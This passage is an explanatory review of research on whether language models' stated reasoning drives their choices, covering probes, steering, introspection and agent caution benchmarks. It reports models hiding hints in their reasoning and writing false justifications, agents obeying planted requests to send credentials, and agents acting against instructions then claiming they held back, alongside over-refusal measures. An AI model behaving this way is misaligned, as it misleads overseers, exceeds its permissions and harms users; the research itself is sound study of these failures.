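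The reasoning may still change some decisions. Suppose a model called a tool in 57% of cases, about the share for which When2Call recommends it. Two unrelated predictions with that base rate would agree 51% of the time, so 80% agreement is well above chance. The early and final predictions still differ in up to a fifth of cases. Some of these will be errors by the early probe, and others will be reversals during the trace. Early agreement was lower for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which the researchers probed but didn't steer, than for the other two models.

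Even a perfect early reading would show only that the written trace came too late to do the weighing. The model could still have weighed its options earlier, because it has already passed the whole prompt through all its layers by then, and options can compete across layers within a single pass, as they did for Springfield and Chicago.

### Answers that come before the explanation

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso did a similar study on answers instead of actions in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (also titled *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*). Their main experiments used five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters that can reason in writing when asked but have no special training in it. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions. The researchers randomised which answer was option A, so the probe had to detect the answer's meaning rather than its letter.

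They also took answers that the models had got right and replaced the reasoning, either with a row of dots or with a version edited to imply the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models:

| Question | AUROC before the reasoning | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
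| Is the action socially acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Is the statement about sport plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Does the conclusion follow? | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes did worst on the logic questions, where written reasoning also improved accuracy most. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on them rose from 65.4% to 89.6%. This makes sense if the models work out those answers as they write. On the anachronism questions, the models seem to have had an answer from the start, since they rarely needed their reasoning to reach it. They still changed that answer more than half the time when they read reasoning that supported a different one, but their own reasoning seldom contained a reason to change it.

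To steer the models, Cox and colleagues added the probe's direction at every token after the prompt. For comparison, they also tried random directions of the same size at right angles to it. Unlike the unrelated direction in the tool study, these random directions also flipped answers. Their flip rate approached 50% as the steering got stronger, which is what we would expect from a model so disrupted that it could only guess. The probe's direction always flipped more answers than the random ones, especially in the larger models.

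When steering produced a wrong answer, the researchers sorted the justification by its fault:

- In a confabulation, the model makes up a false premise that supports the answer. One trace called Lionel Messi a basketball player.
- In a case of non-entailment, the premises are true but the answer doesn't follow. One model noted that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.
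- In what they call a hallucination, the premises are false and the answer doesn't follow from them either.

The researchers argue that confabulating a well-chosen false premise requires intact reasoning, so steering had not simply broken the model. They also argue that non-entailment shows the answer changing without support from the written reasoning. Both arguments have some force. But in a random sample of 200 of these traces, the language model that judged them classed 108, more than half, as incoherent, compared with 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. The researchers also acknowledge that, because steering acted on the tokens that state the answer, it could have caused the non-entailment by changing those tokens directly.

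They also checked which words the probe directions favour. For Gemma 2 9B on anachronisms, one of the top words was "impossible". The direction may therefore represent an assessment of the sentence, from which the answer follows, rather than a plan to answer "yes". This difference matters mainly for actions, because a model can judge that no tool fits and call one anyway, as the "Baby Shark" trace showed.

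Steering barely changed the answers of the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, even where the probe could read its answer. Cox and colleagues suspect that such models depend more on what they write. The steering method may also be unsuited to this model. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because they thought its architecture needed a different technique.

### Early forecasts

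Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied Eternis-Forecaster, a family of models trained to predict world events from news articles in the prompt. They report that the models' forecasts were largely fixed before reasoning began. They tested this by making the models answer before any reasoning, not by using probes, and this mostly recovered the answers and stated confidence that the models would later give.

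Forced answers brought up the candidates, but reasoning still sharpened the choice among them and slightly improved accuracy. The researchers used the spread of the forced answers to decide which questions needed a full reasoning trace, which cut token use by 30% to 47% without reducing accuracy. A wide spread before the reasoning is a sign that the choice is still open, and the extra tokens were useful in those cases.

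The study also used a probe to detect the effect of removing an article from the prompt. The size of the change in the forecast correlated at 0.57 with the change in the probe's activations, but only at 0.22 with the change in the written reasoning.

### A decision that forms late

The model in *Why2Speak*, Qwen3-8B, seems to decide much later. It follows a group conversation and has to either speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning began, a probe predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.664, compared with 0.631 for a classifier that saw only the text. Probes still scored between 0.64 and 0.68 a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the trace, but 0.976 at the end.

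The researchers also trained a version of the model to decide without reasoning. A probe at the end of the prompt predicted that version's decisions with an AUROC of 0.997, against 0.621 from the text alone. So a probe in that position can find a decision when there is one. (The version that decided at once was also the better judge of when to speak, much like the expert who acts well from habit.)

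Each conversation had one of five kinds of gap, such as a factual error or an undefined concept. In the reasoning version, a probe identified the kind of gap 51% of the time before the reasoning and 34% at the end. Chance is 20%, and probes trained on shuffled labels reached about 29%. The model apparently represented the kind of gap first and selected its response later.

The flat stretch in the middle is open to doubt because it rests on 196 examples and on linear probes that read one token at a time. A probe of that kind missed most of R1's answers in the study by Boppana and colleagues. The conversations were also three-line reconstructions, and full conversations showed a modest early signal that the text didn't account for.

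Changing the reasoning gives further evidence that it mattered. With reasoning turned off, the untrained model spoke up on 98.9% of the occasions that called for silence, compared with 23.2% with reasoning on. Part of this gap is just a difference between two modes of the same model, because cutting a trace in half changed many decisions but replacing the missing half with neutral filler changed even more. Compared with filler, half a trace of real reasoning modestly but reliably pulled decisions back towards the ones the model made after a full trace.

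### The word about to be written

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, identify a problem with probes placed inside a trace. A model that compares options writes their names, and just before it writes each one, its activations must contain the information needed to produce it. A probe can detect this information, and a researcher can mistake it for a decision.

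Their test, emission-controlled probing, goes like this:

1. In a trace that ends in the right answer, they find the first place where the model names a wrong option, provided it has not yet named the right one.
2. They record the activations one token earlier.
3. They train one probe to predict the option that the model is about to name, and a second probe of the same design to predict the final answer.
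4. They compare each probe with its own chance level.

With $K$ options, a guess at the final answer is right $1/K$ of the time. The option about to be named is never the right answer here, so a probe that had learned only to rule out the right answer would score $1/(K-1)$. The emission gap is the difference between the two probes after subtracting these averages:

$$\Delta = \left[\text{Acc}_{\text{next}} - \overline{1/(K-1)}\right] - \left[\text{Acc}_{\text{final}} - \overline{1/K}\right].$$

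They ran this on 353 synthetic puzzles with Qwen3.5-4B, which they asked to write out its reasoning as ordinary text. The first probe identified the option the model was about to name with 0.966 accuracy (chance was 0.234). The second identified the model's final answer with 0.221 accuracy (chance was 0.186). The first probe's margin over chance was therefore about 0.70 larger than the second's. Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result.

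They also probed for the final answer as the model approached its conclusion. The probe's accuracy rose from 0.182 at sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared there to 0.393 at four tokens before and 0.857 at one token before. It fell to 0.389 two tokens after the model wrote the answer. If the probe had been detecting a settled decision, its accuracy should not have dropped as soon as the model stated that decision.

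Han and colleagues tested whether the second probe was too weak by planting a signal for the right answer in the activations. At a tenth of full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy to 0.317, so the probe could detect it, though the model might encode its answer in some other form. In an exploratory experiment, they replaced the activations before one option with activations from before another. The model then named the other option next in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the swap. A separate attempt to steer the answer failed its own check, so it is as inconclusive as the ineffective activation edits in the grid world.

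These puzzles have to be worked out. A probe on the prompt found no sign of the final answer, so at the first wrong option there may have been no decision to find. The experiment shows that an option can be highly readable without being the model's choice. It doesn't show that models never choose early, and Han and colleagues supply a counterexample themselves. They ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, using general-knowledge questions from MMLU and an attention probe over the whole trace so far, and the order reversed:

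| Accuracy above baseline | Option named next | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, puzzles | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, puzzles | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 0.23 | 0.63 |

The probe could read the final answer before the trace had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time, so it was predicting the model's answer rather than the correct one. This fits the early confidence that Boppana and colleagues found on easy questions.

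The model, task, probe and positions all changed between the two settings, so we don't know which reversed the order. An attempt to vary them separately failed because some of the probes didn't train properly. In a later exploratory run, Qwen3.5-4B favoured the final answer on MMLU, although it had favoured the next option on the puzzles, which suggests the model alone isn't the explanation. I would guess the task is, since a model can recall many MMLU answers but has to derive the answer to a puzzle.

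The objection applies more strongly to probes at the end of a trace, such as the final probe in the tool study and the one that scored 0.976 in *Why2Speak*. These probes sit just before the action, so their near-perfect scores are weak evidence of when the model decided. Before the first token of reasoning, the model is about to write something like "The user said", so the next word can't explain a high score. The wording of the prompt is a bigger concern there.

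Reading what a model is about to write can still help catch an action. In *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash before the command is written*, Sarfati placed a probe at the token that opens a tool call while the model was fixing software bugs. The probe distinguished commands that would change an existing file from harmless commands of the same type with an AUROC of 0.986. No reasoning preceded 58.4% of the overwrites, so a monitor that read only the reasoning trace would have had nothing to examine in those cases. The model was allowed to make all of these overwrites, so we don't know whether the probe would work as well on forbidden ones.

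### What a sound probe study needs

To support the claim that a model decided before it reasoned, a study now needs at least the following:

1. A baseline that sees only the text, and a separate score for cases where the model chose wrongly.
2. Several runs from each prompt, to find out whether the choice was settled or the model only leaned one way.
3. For any probe inside the trace, a second probe at the same position for the option about to be named, with its own chance level.
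4. A planted signal that the probe can recover, before anyone treats a failure to find a decision as evidence that there was none.
5. Steering that stops when the reasoning starts, compared with equally large pushes in other directions.

None of the studies here does all five. The last would require only a small change to the experiment by Esakkiraja and colleagues, which is to intervene on the model only while it reads the prompt and then let it reason undisturbed. If the tool call still flipped, the model's state before reasoning would have a substantial influence on the action. If the model reasoned its way back to its original choice, the reasoning would be changing the decision, as deliberation is supposed to.

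## Whether the stated considerations carry the weight they are given

A probe or a forced answer can show when a model came to favour an option, but not which considerations led it to do so. Suppose the server agent writes that it gives more weight to the risk of losing files than to the cost of storing them. An experimenter can test that claim against the agent's behaviour over many choices.

### Recovering weights from choices

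The usual method is to offer the model many pairs of options that differ on several attributes and record which one it picks. Researchers then find the weights that best predict the choices, using a logistic regression:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\sum_k w_k (x_{Ak} - x_{Bk})\right)}.$$

Here $x_{Ak}$ is how well option A does on attribute $k$, and $w_k$ is that attribute's weight. Each attribute is usually divided by its range, so that $w_k$ measures the effect of going from the worst value on offer to the best.

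Suppose the server agent chooses between ways of freeing up space, each scored from 0 to 1 on cheapness and on safety. Its choices fit weights of 4 for cheapness and 2 for safety. But the agent says that safety counts twice as much as cheapness, which would be 2 and 4 on the same scale. The two sets of weights predict these choices:

| Option A compared with option B | A's share, fitted weights | A's share, stated weights |
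|---|---|---|
| Cheaper by 0.5, equally safe | 88% | 73% |
| Equally cheap, safer by 0.5 | 73% | 88% |
| Cheaper by 0.5, less safe by 0.5 | 73% | 27% |

Option A wins the first two comparisons under either set of weights, so a few easy choices would hardly reveal that the weights differ. The difference becomes obvious when the cheaper option is less safe.

The ratio between the regression weights is more informative than their size. If the agent's choice is a single token, doubling the temperature halves every weight but doesn't change the ratio. The attributes also have to vary independently. If every cheap option is risky, the regression can't separate a preference for cheap options from a preference for risky ones.

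Weights fitted to a model's decisions can be very stable. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fitted them for language models that judge other models' answers. The weights from one half of a judge's decisions closely matched those from the other half (reliability of 0.911 to 0.986), while different judges' weights correlated at only 0.609 on average. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), a weighted sum of candidates' attributes accounted for 90% of the variation in Gemini 2.0's scores.

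*JudgeProfile* points out that such weights describe the judge's behaviour, not its internal computation. They are still evidence of weighing in the functional sense, because if the experimenter varies an attribute at random and the model's choices change with it, the attribute affects the model's choice.

### Models trained to hold hidden weights

A model could describe its ordinary preferences by common sense, since almost anyone would guess that a buyer wants a quiet vacuum cleaner. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, therefore gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini arbitrary preferences:

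1. They made up 100 cases in which a character chooses one kind of thing, such as Jason Bourne choosing a central vacuum system. Each kind had five attributes, with random weights between −100 and 100.
2. They trained the models on pairs of options, with the answer A or B that followed from the weights. The weights themselves never appeared.
3. They fitted a logistic regression to the models' choices on new pairs, which gave the weights that the models had learned.
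4. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute.

The learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87, according to the summary in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026). The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, which accounts for about 29% and 25% of the variation. The models were neither guessing the weights from common sense, since the weights were random, nor inferring them from their own choices, which they could not see.

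Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation they know of for people describing their own weights is about 0.80.

The training also helped with 100 new characters for whom the models had no trained preferences. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is harder to interpret because the models chose for these characters using common-sense beliefs about what such people want, and could have used the same beliefs to write their reports. The training may have taught them to express those beliefs as numbers.

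A more basic objection is that an accurate report may not come from the process that makes the choice. While learning to choose for Jason Bourne, a model might also have stored the fact that he dislikes noise, and it could report this fact without using whatever drives its choices. Plunkett and colleagues accept that training could have had this side effect and do not claim that the models introspect.

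*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a more favourable view. It cites a study in which researchers used only a steering vector to make a model prefer risk, and the model remained aware of this preference. The paper infers that such self-knowledge is at least partly introspective. However, a vector that makes a model choose risky options might also make it more likely to write "risk-seeking" when asked about itself, even if it does not monitor its choices. A survey of the wider literature, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), reports mixed evidence on whether models have privileged access to their own states.

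### Choices that follow the weights before the reports do

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on open models from the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The replication is not fully independent, since Plunkett worked on both studies, but using open models allowed the researchers to examine the models' internals.

Models of every size learned to choose according to the hidden weights, reaching a correlation of about 0.9, but only the largest began to report them. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up giving reports that tended to run opposite to their choices, and Atkinson and colleagues can't explain why.

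In a tuned version of the largest model, the two abilities arrived at different times:

| Training steps | Choices and intended weights | Reports and weights shown in choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At 1,000 steps, the model already weighed five attributes quite consistently, but its reports, which it hadn't been trained to make, revealed little about how it weighed them. Accurate reports don't always lag behind consistent weighing, since a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model learned to report accurately without a similar delay.

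The researchers suspect that a model can report the weights it gives to considerations only if it stores them in early enough layers for its existing mechanisms for describing things to use. When they removed the trained additions layer by layer, the later version of the model responded to removals five or six layers earlier than the first version did. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on all 40 layers reported its weights poorly, but training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, to force early storage, produced markedly better reports.

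They then tested whether choices and reports share a cause. They took the two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model and gave each a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for one new character at a time. This produced 32 pairs of adapters. Both adapters in a pair chose about equally well, but only one reported accurately. For every adapter, they estimated how much each of its parts contributed to the choices and to the reports. These two patterns of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. When the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the other, the accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same effect.

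This weakens the objection that the model recites a separately stored fact, at least for the accurate reporters as a group. But individual scores overlapped, and Atkinson and colleagues note that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose report is true but does not come from the process it describes. All the accurate reporters were built on the version with more training, so the extra training might have made the patterns more similar for some other reason.

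### Raising one consideration until the choice switches

Experimenters can also strengthen one consideration step by step while holding everything else fixed. Biologists do this with animals, for example by testing how much cold an animal will tolerate for better food. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, adapted the idea to a text game. The model picks 1, 2 or 3, gets that many points, and is told to maximise points. But the prompt says that picking 3 also brings a momentary feeling of pain, at a level from 1 to 10. The researchers ran each level 50 times on nine models. Without any penalty, every model picked 3 every time.

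On the numerical scale, six of the nine models picked 3 less often as the pain increased. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ clearly switched from mostly taking the points to mostly avoiding the pain. Keeling and colleagues fitted a logistic curve with intercept $\beta_0$ and slope $\beta_1$, which crosses 50% at a pain level of $-\beta_0/\beta_1$. Claude's switch was the sharpest. Each extra point of pain multiplied its odds of picking 3 by 0.06, so odds of 19 to 1 would become roughly even after one point and about 1 to 15 after two. For the small Llama 3.1 8B, the factor was 0.90, so each point lowered the odds by only 10%.

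Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain at every level. The results also depended on the wording. When the researchers described the pain in words, Command R+ gave up the points as the pain grew more intense, but went back to taking them when it was "excruciating". In the version where picking the lower-scoring number brought pleasure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept taking the points however intense the pleasure was.

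A graded switch shows that the size of the consideration matters, and not only whether the prompt mentions it. It doesn't show that the model compares pain with points. Like the thermostat with a noisy sensor, a model with a fixed limit on pain could produce the same curve, so the experiment would also have to vary the points. If the model adds up weighted considerations, then picking 3 over 2 is worth $w_{\text{points}}\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in points, and the switch should come at a pain level of

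$$\frac{w_{\text{points}}\,\Delta}{w_{\text{pain}}}.$$

If the model weighs points against pain, doubling the gap in points should double the level of pain at which it switches, whereas a model following a fixed rule about pain would still switch at the same level.

The game does not show that the models feel anything either, and Keeling and colleagues say it isn't a decisive test for sentience. They say the results suggest that some models have a detailed picture of how pain and pleasure motivate behavior. Models could have learned this from what people write.

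### The reason a model names

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested newer models on choices where several considerations varied at once. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high (for drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability), and each option was better than the other on at least one. The model chose an option and named the attribute that mattered most. The researchers fitted attribute weights to the model's choices on 400 problems and used them to predict its choices on 100 others.

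The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the choices, so the models responded to the attributes fairly consistently. But the attribute the model named contributed most, according to those weights, only 61.0% of the time.

The possible range for this second figure is narrower than 0 to 100%. The weights predict the wrong choice in a fifth of cases, and in those cases the attribute they pick out favours the option the model rejected. A model that always cites something in favour of its choice therefore can't score much above 80%. By a rough count, a model that named a favourable attribute at random would score about 50%. The real models scored closer to 50% than to 80%.

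The models did distinguish relevant attributes from irrelevant ones, though. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it less than 1% of the time. With reasoning turned on, the named attribute matched the fitted one more often in three of the four model families. It matched less often in the fourth, Ministral, but turning reasoning on there meant using a different version of the model.

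### Hints that go unmentioned

A model's stated reasoning can also leave out a consideration that affected its answer. To test for this, researchers put a hint in the prompt that points to a particular answer, check whether the model switches to that answer, and look for the hint in the reasoning. Turpin, Michael and colleagues began this line of work in 2023 with *Language models don't always say what they think*. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an early test in which the correct answer came first in every example in the prompt, and the models followed the pattern.

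In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reasoning models mention the hints they use to answer questions. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026). In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications instead of mentioning the hint.

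These percentages depend heavily on the test, so a single one is weak evidence of how open a model is in general. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. In *Lie to Me* (2026), R1's rate averaged 66.6% but ranged from 31.0% to 87.8% depending on the type of hint. Across all the models in that study, the average was 34.2% for hints that appealed to consistency and 73.8% for hints involving a grader.

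The test may also count some harmless omissions. If the model was close to a threshold between two answers, it might have switched without the hint, and then the hint would have had no influence to report.

### Hints that work through the text

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025; appeared at ACL 2026), Zaman and Srivastava argue that a reasoning trace that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false. They used three kinds of hint: a remark that a Stanford professor favours an answer, the answer in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking the answer. When three small models switched their answers after being given a hint, at least 80% of the traces did not mention it, much as in earlier work.

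They then tested whether these traces still affected the answer. Replacing the whole trace with three dots changed the answer in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. Another test altered the model's parameters to make it unlearn one reasoning step at a time. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

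Their most direct evidence separates two routes by which a hint can act. Let $x$ be the prompt and $c$ the trace that the model writes from it, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the prompt with the hint and the resulting trace. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over questions,

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c).$$

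Suppose the server agent would delete the directory with probability 0.3, and someone adds a note saying that an administrator thinks the directory can be deleted. If the agent sees the note but keeps its old reasoning, and the probability rises to 0.4, the note's direct effect is 0.1. If the agent doesn't see the note but is given the reasoning it would have written after reading it, and the probability rises to 0.6, the indirect effect is 0.3. Most of the note's influence would then pass through the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions the note. For example, the note might have led the agent to list more reasons for deleting.

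The indirect effect of the professor hint was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect with the metadata hint, which gives the answer away, and usually smaller with the black squares.

This is good evidence that a trace can carry the influence of a hint it doesn't mention. It is weaker evidence that the reasons in the trace produce the answer, because a trace may end by stating the hinted answer and the model could just copy it, as the grid agent may have copied the last move it read. Removing the conclusion from each trace before transplanting it would help to show whether the model uses the reasons or copies the answer. The language model that checked whether traces mentioned the hint also caught only 31% of those that did. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and unlearning tests on traces without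 any of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions, but they describe no such check for the two routes.

They also sampled many traces per question. With the professor hint, one model's chance of mentioning the hint at least once rose to nearly 90% after 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that single traces are incomplete, but a model that mentioned the hint at random in 13% of traces would also reach 89% after 16 attempts. Their better argument is that the chance barely rose for the other two hints in the small models, so the kind of hint seems to determine whether the model can mention it at all.

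### Weighing in the choices and in the text

Choices and text are separate kinds of evidence, and a model can show weighing in one but not the other. The Qwen model at 1,000 training steps weighed five attributes in its choices, but its reports barely reflected them. The models in the pain game mostly answered with a single digit, so any weighing they did usually left no text to examine.

A model can also write out considerations that don't affect its choice. When the metadata revealed the answer, the larger models that Zaman and Srivastava tested still wrote out reasoning, but in nearly all cases replacing it with dots left the answer unchanged (Qwen3-32B was an exception on one set of questions). Reasoning that Qwen3-32B wrote with this hint even lowered the probability of the hinted answer when the researchers moved that reasoning to a prompt without the hint. The tool-calling models also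 wrote plausible reasons for calls that an experimenter had induced by steering.

The server agent's sentence about risk therefore needs two tests. Varying cost and risk over many cases would show whether the agent gives risk more weight than cost. Removing the sentence, and resampling until the idea no longer reappears, would show whether writing it affected the choice. An agent might protect files consistently without needing the sentence, or might depend on the sentence in this case but choose the cheaper option in most others.

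## Whether agents slow down before irreversible actions

If the server agent actually weighs the risk of losing files, that risk should affect how long it thinks as well as what it chooses. If it moves a directory to the trash by mistake, someone can put it back in a minute, but a mistakenly deleted directory with no backup may be gone for good. People tend to take more care over actions that are hard to undo, and decision theory explains how much more care is worth taking.

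### The value of further thought

The account comes from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who published it in 1991 and called it rational metareasoning. An agent treats each further piece of thinking as something it can buy. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) explains the rule. Let $b$ be what the agent believes now, $b'$ what it will believe after a computation $c$, and $U(a \mid b)$ how good action $a$ looks given those beliefs. The value of the computation is then

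$$\text{VOC}(c,b) = \mathbb{E}_{b'}\left[\max_a U(a \mid b')\right] - \max_a U(a \mid b) - \text{cost}(c).$$

The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the choice minus the loss caused by the delay. The agent keeps thinking while some computation has a positive value, and then acts.

Suppose checking the directory again has a 5% chance of preventing a loss of 1,000. The check is worth 50, so the agent should do it if the loss from the delay is less than that. If the loss it could prevent is only 10, the same check is worth 0.5.

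Reversibility matters because it limits the loss from a mistake. If someone can restore deleted files for 10, the loss from a wrong deletion is about 10, however valuable the files are. High stakes alone don't justify a pause, because thinking helps only if it can change the choice, and it can also make the choice worse. If thinking corrects an error in 5% of cases and introduces one in 4%, the average net gain with 1,000 at stake is 10. The agent in the grid world was close to that position, since it switched to a best move only slightly more often than away from one.

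*Learning to select computations* (2017) uses a more far-sighted version, which values a computation together with the best computations that could follow it. This matters when one check is useless without another. Finding out which program created the directory may not help the agent decide until it also finds out whether anyone still runs that program. An agent that valued each check separately might skip both.

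### Reasoning length and the value of an answer

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested whether models think longer when an answer is worth more. They gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems. Each exam had a single budget of reasoning tokens and showed the points beside each problem. In one version, they drew the points at random from 1 to 15, so the points had nothing to do with difficulty or position. They split each reasoning trace at the question labels and counted the tokens spent on each problem.

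| Correlation between tokens spent on a problem and | 5 problems | 10 problems | 20 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| its position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| its difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| its points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the problems in order and used fewer tokens on the later ones. In the longest exams, the five open models did substantial work on only 40% of the problems, so choosing the ones worth more points would have helped. The result for the shortest exams reflects less badly on these five models, because they reached 80% of the problems and had less need to choose. Telling the models to plan their token budget made them spread tokens more evenly, but didn't lead them to use more on the problems worth more points.

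Changing how many points a problem is worth varies the stakes without changing the problem or its answer. But losing an exam mark is very different from losing a directory. Training on problems with right answers also usually gives the same reward for each one, so these models may never have had a reason to learn that some answers deserve more thought. The earlier finding that nine of ten models used fewer tokens when the stakes were high also doesn't support the idea that models slow down when more is at risk.

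### Asking before acting

An agent can also slow down by asking the user. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) studied this with short scenarios that give a model an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The core of the benchmark is 48 matched pairs of scenarios designed to differ in one feature. In one pair, the user asks the model to clean up generated files. The proposed action in one scenario moves a thumbnail to the trash for 30 days, and in the other it deletes the thumbnail permanently. Ten models judged every scenario five times.

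| Change within the pair | Fall in the share of trials in which the model acts, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user did not ask for this action | 78 to 100 |
| Nobody can undo the action | 17 to 63 |
| A mistake would cost more | 0 to 65 |
| Other people will see the result | −2 to 17 |

All ten models acted less often when the action was irreversible, though some hardly changed. These are the most direct results on reversibility, but they have a serious flaw. Pochampally reviewed the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility and found that 13 also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. On the remaining pairs, the effect of stakes was quite different for some models, falling from 41.7 points to 12.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol and rising from 65 to 100 for Claude Opus 4.8. Each feature was also tested in only three families of scenarios.

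When Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, every model stopped to ask less often than it had when judging proposed actions. Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell from 32.5% to 20.0%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 47.5% to 4.2%. The drop has several possible causes, because the tool version no longer showed the model a proposed action and its prompt never mentioned permission. Still, a model's answers about when it should ask are a poor guide to how often it will.

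*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) also tested how agents respond when their tasks contain planted requests from people other than the user. Averaged over 16 models, the agents complied with 45.9% of requests for a reversible change, such as a new setting, and 44.8% of requests to move money or send out credentials. The two kinds of request came from different scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios could be hiding an effect of severity.

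### Telling judgement from a habit of refusing

An agent that stops before every risky action may have no judgement, because an agent that refuses everything would also stop. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should act in the first version of each task, while the second changes one detail of the request, the environment or the tools so that acting would be wrong. For example, a file's own data may give its version as 2024 while the official registry gives 2025. The agent passes the pair only if it acts in the first version and refuses or asks for clarification in the second.

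An agent that always acts fails the second version of each pair, and one that always refuses fails the first, so both score zero. An agent that ignores the details and acts with probability $p$ passes both versions with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%.

The average score for 17 models was 45.7%, so the models do tell the versions apart to some extent. But 13 of them scored below 50%, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 59.5%. The two halves of the score are informative:

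| | Acted when it should (%) | Held back when it should (%) | Sum minus 100 | Pairs passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 65.4 | 55.9 | 59.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5 | 79.0 | 55.5 | 59.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7 | 43.6 | 35.3 | 39.7 |

The third column roughly measures how well a model distinguishes the versions, regardless of its general readiness to act. A model that ignored the details would score zero. Opus 4.7 held back far more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro but was no better at recognizing when it should, so testing only the should-refuse versions would have made its judgment look much better than Gemini's. The measure is a little harsh because stopping without giving a reason counted as a failure. This happened in 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have held back, but giving partial credit for it hardly changed the ranking.

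In 115 runs (2.6%), the agent took an action it should have withheld, then told the user it had refrained. Liu and colleagues call this post-hoc abstention. GPT-5.1 did it in about a tenth of the runs where it should have withheld a change to the environment. In a related failure, seven models cancelled a flight and only then noticed that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. In 74% of the failures where a warning sign appeared during the task, the agent had received the sign in a tool result before it went ahead.

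The models were no more careful when an action would change something. Liu and colleagues compared tasks that required a change, such as sending an email or deleting a file, with tasks that required only a report. The models correctly held back 58.5% of the time on the first kind and 61.8% on the second. These were different tasks, and many changes can be undone, so the comparison doesn't isolate irreversibility. But if irreversibility strongly affected these agents, we would expect to see some sign of it here.

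### Trying every option from the same point

If the server agent asks the owner and the task ends well, the log doesn't show whether deleting at once would have ended just as well. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, found out by running the alternatives:

1. They saved the state of a simulated environment at a point where the agent had to choose its next step.
2. They made a copy for each kind of step available: ask the user, search without changing anything, make a reversible change, or make an irreversible one.
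3. In each copy, they forced the agent to take that kind of step for one turn and then let it finish the task freely.
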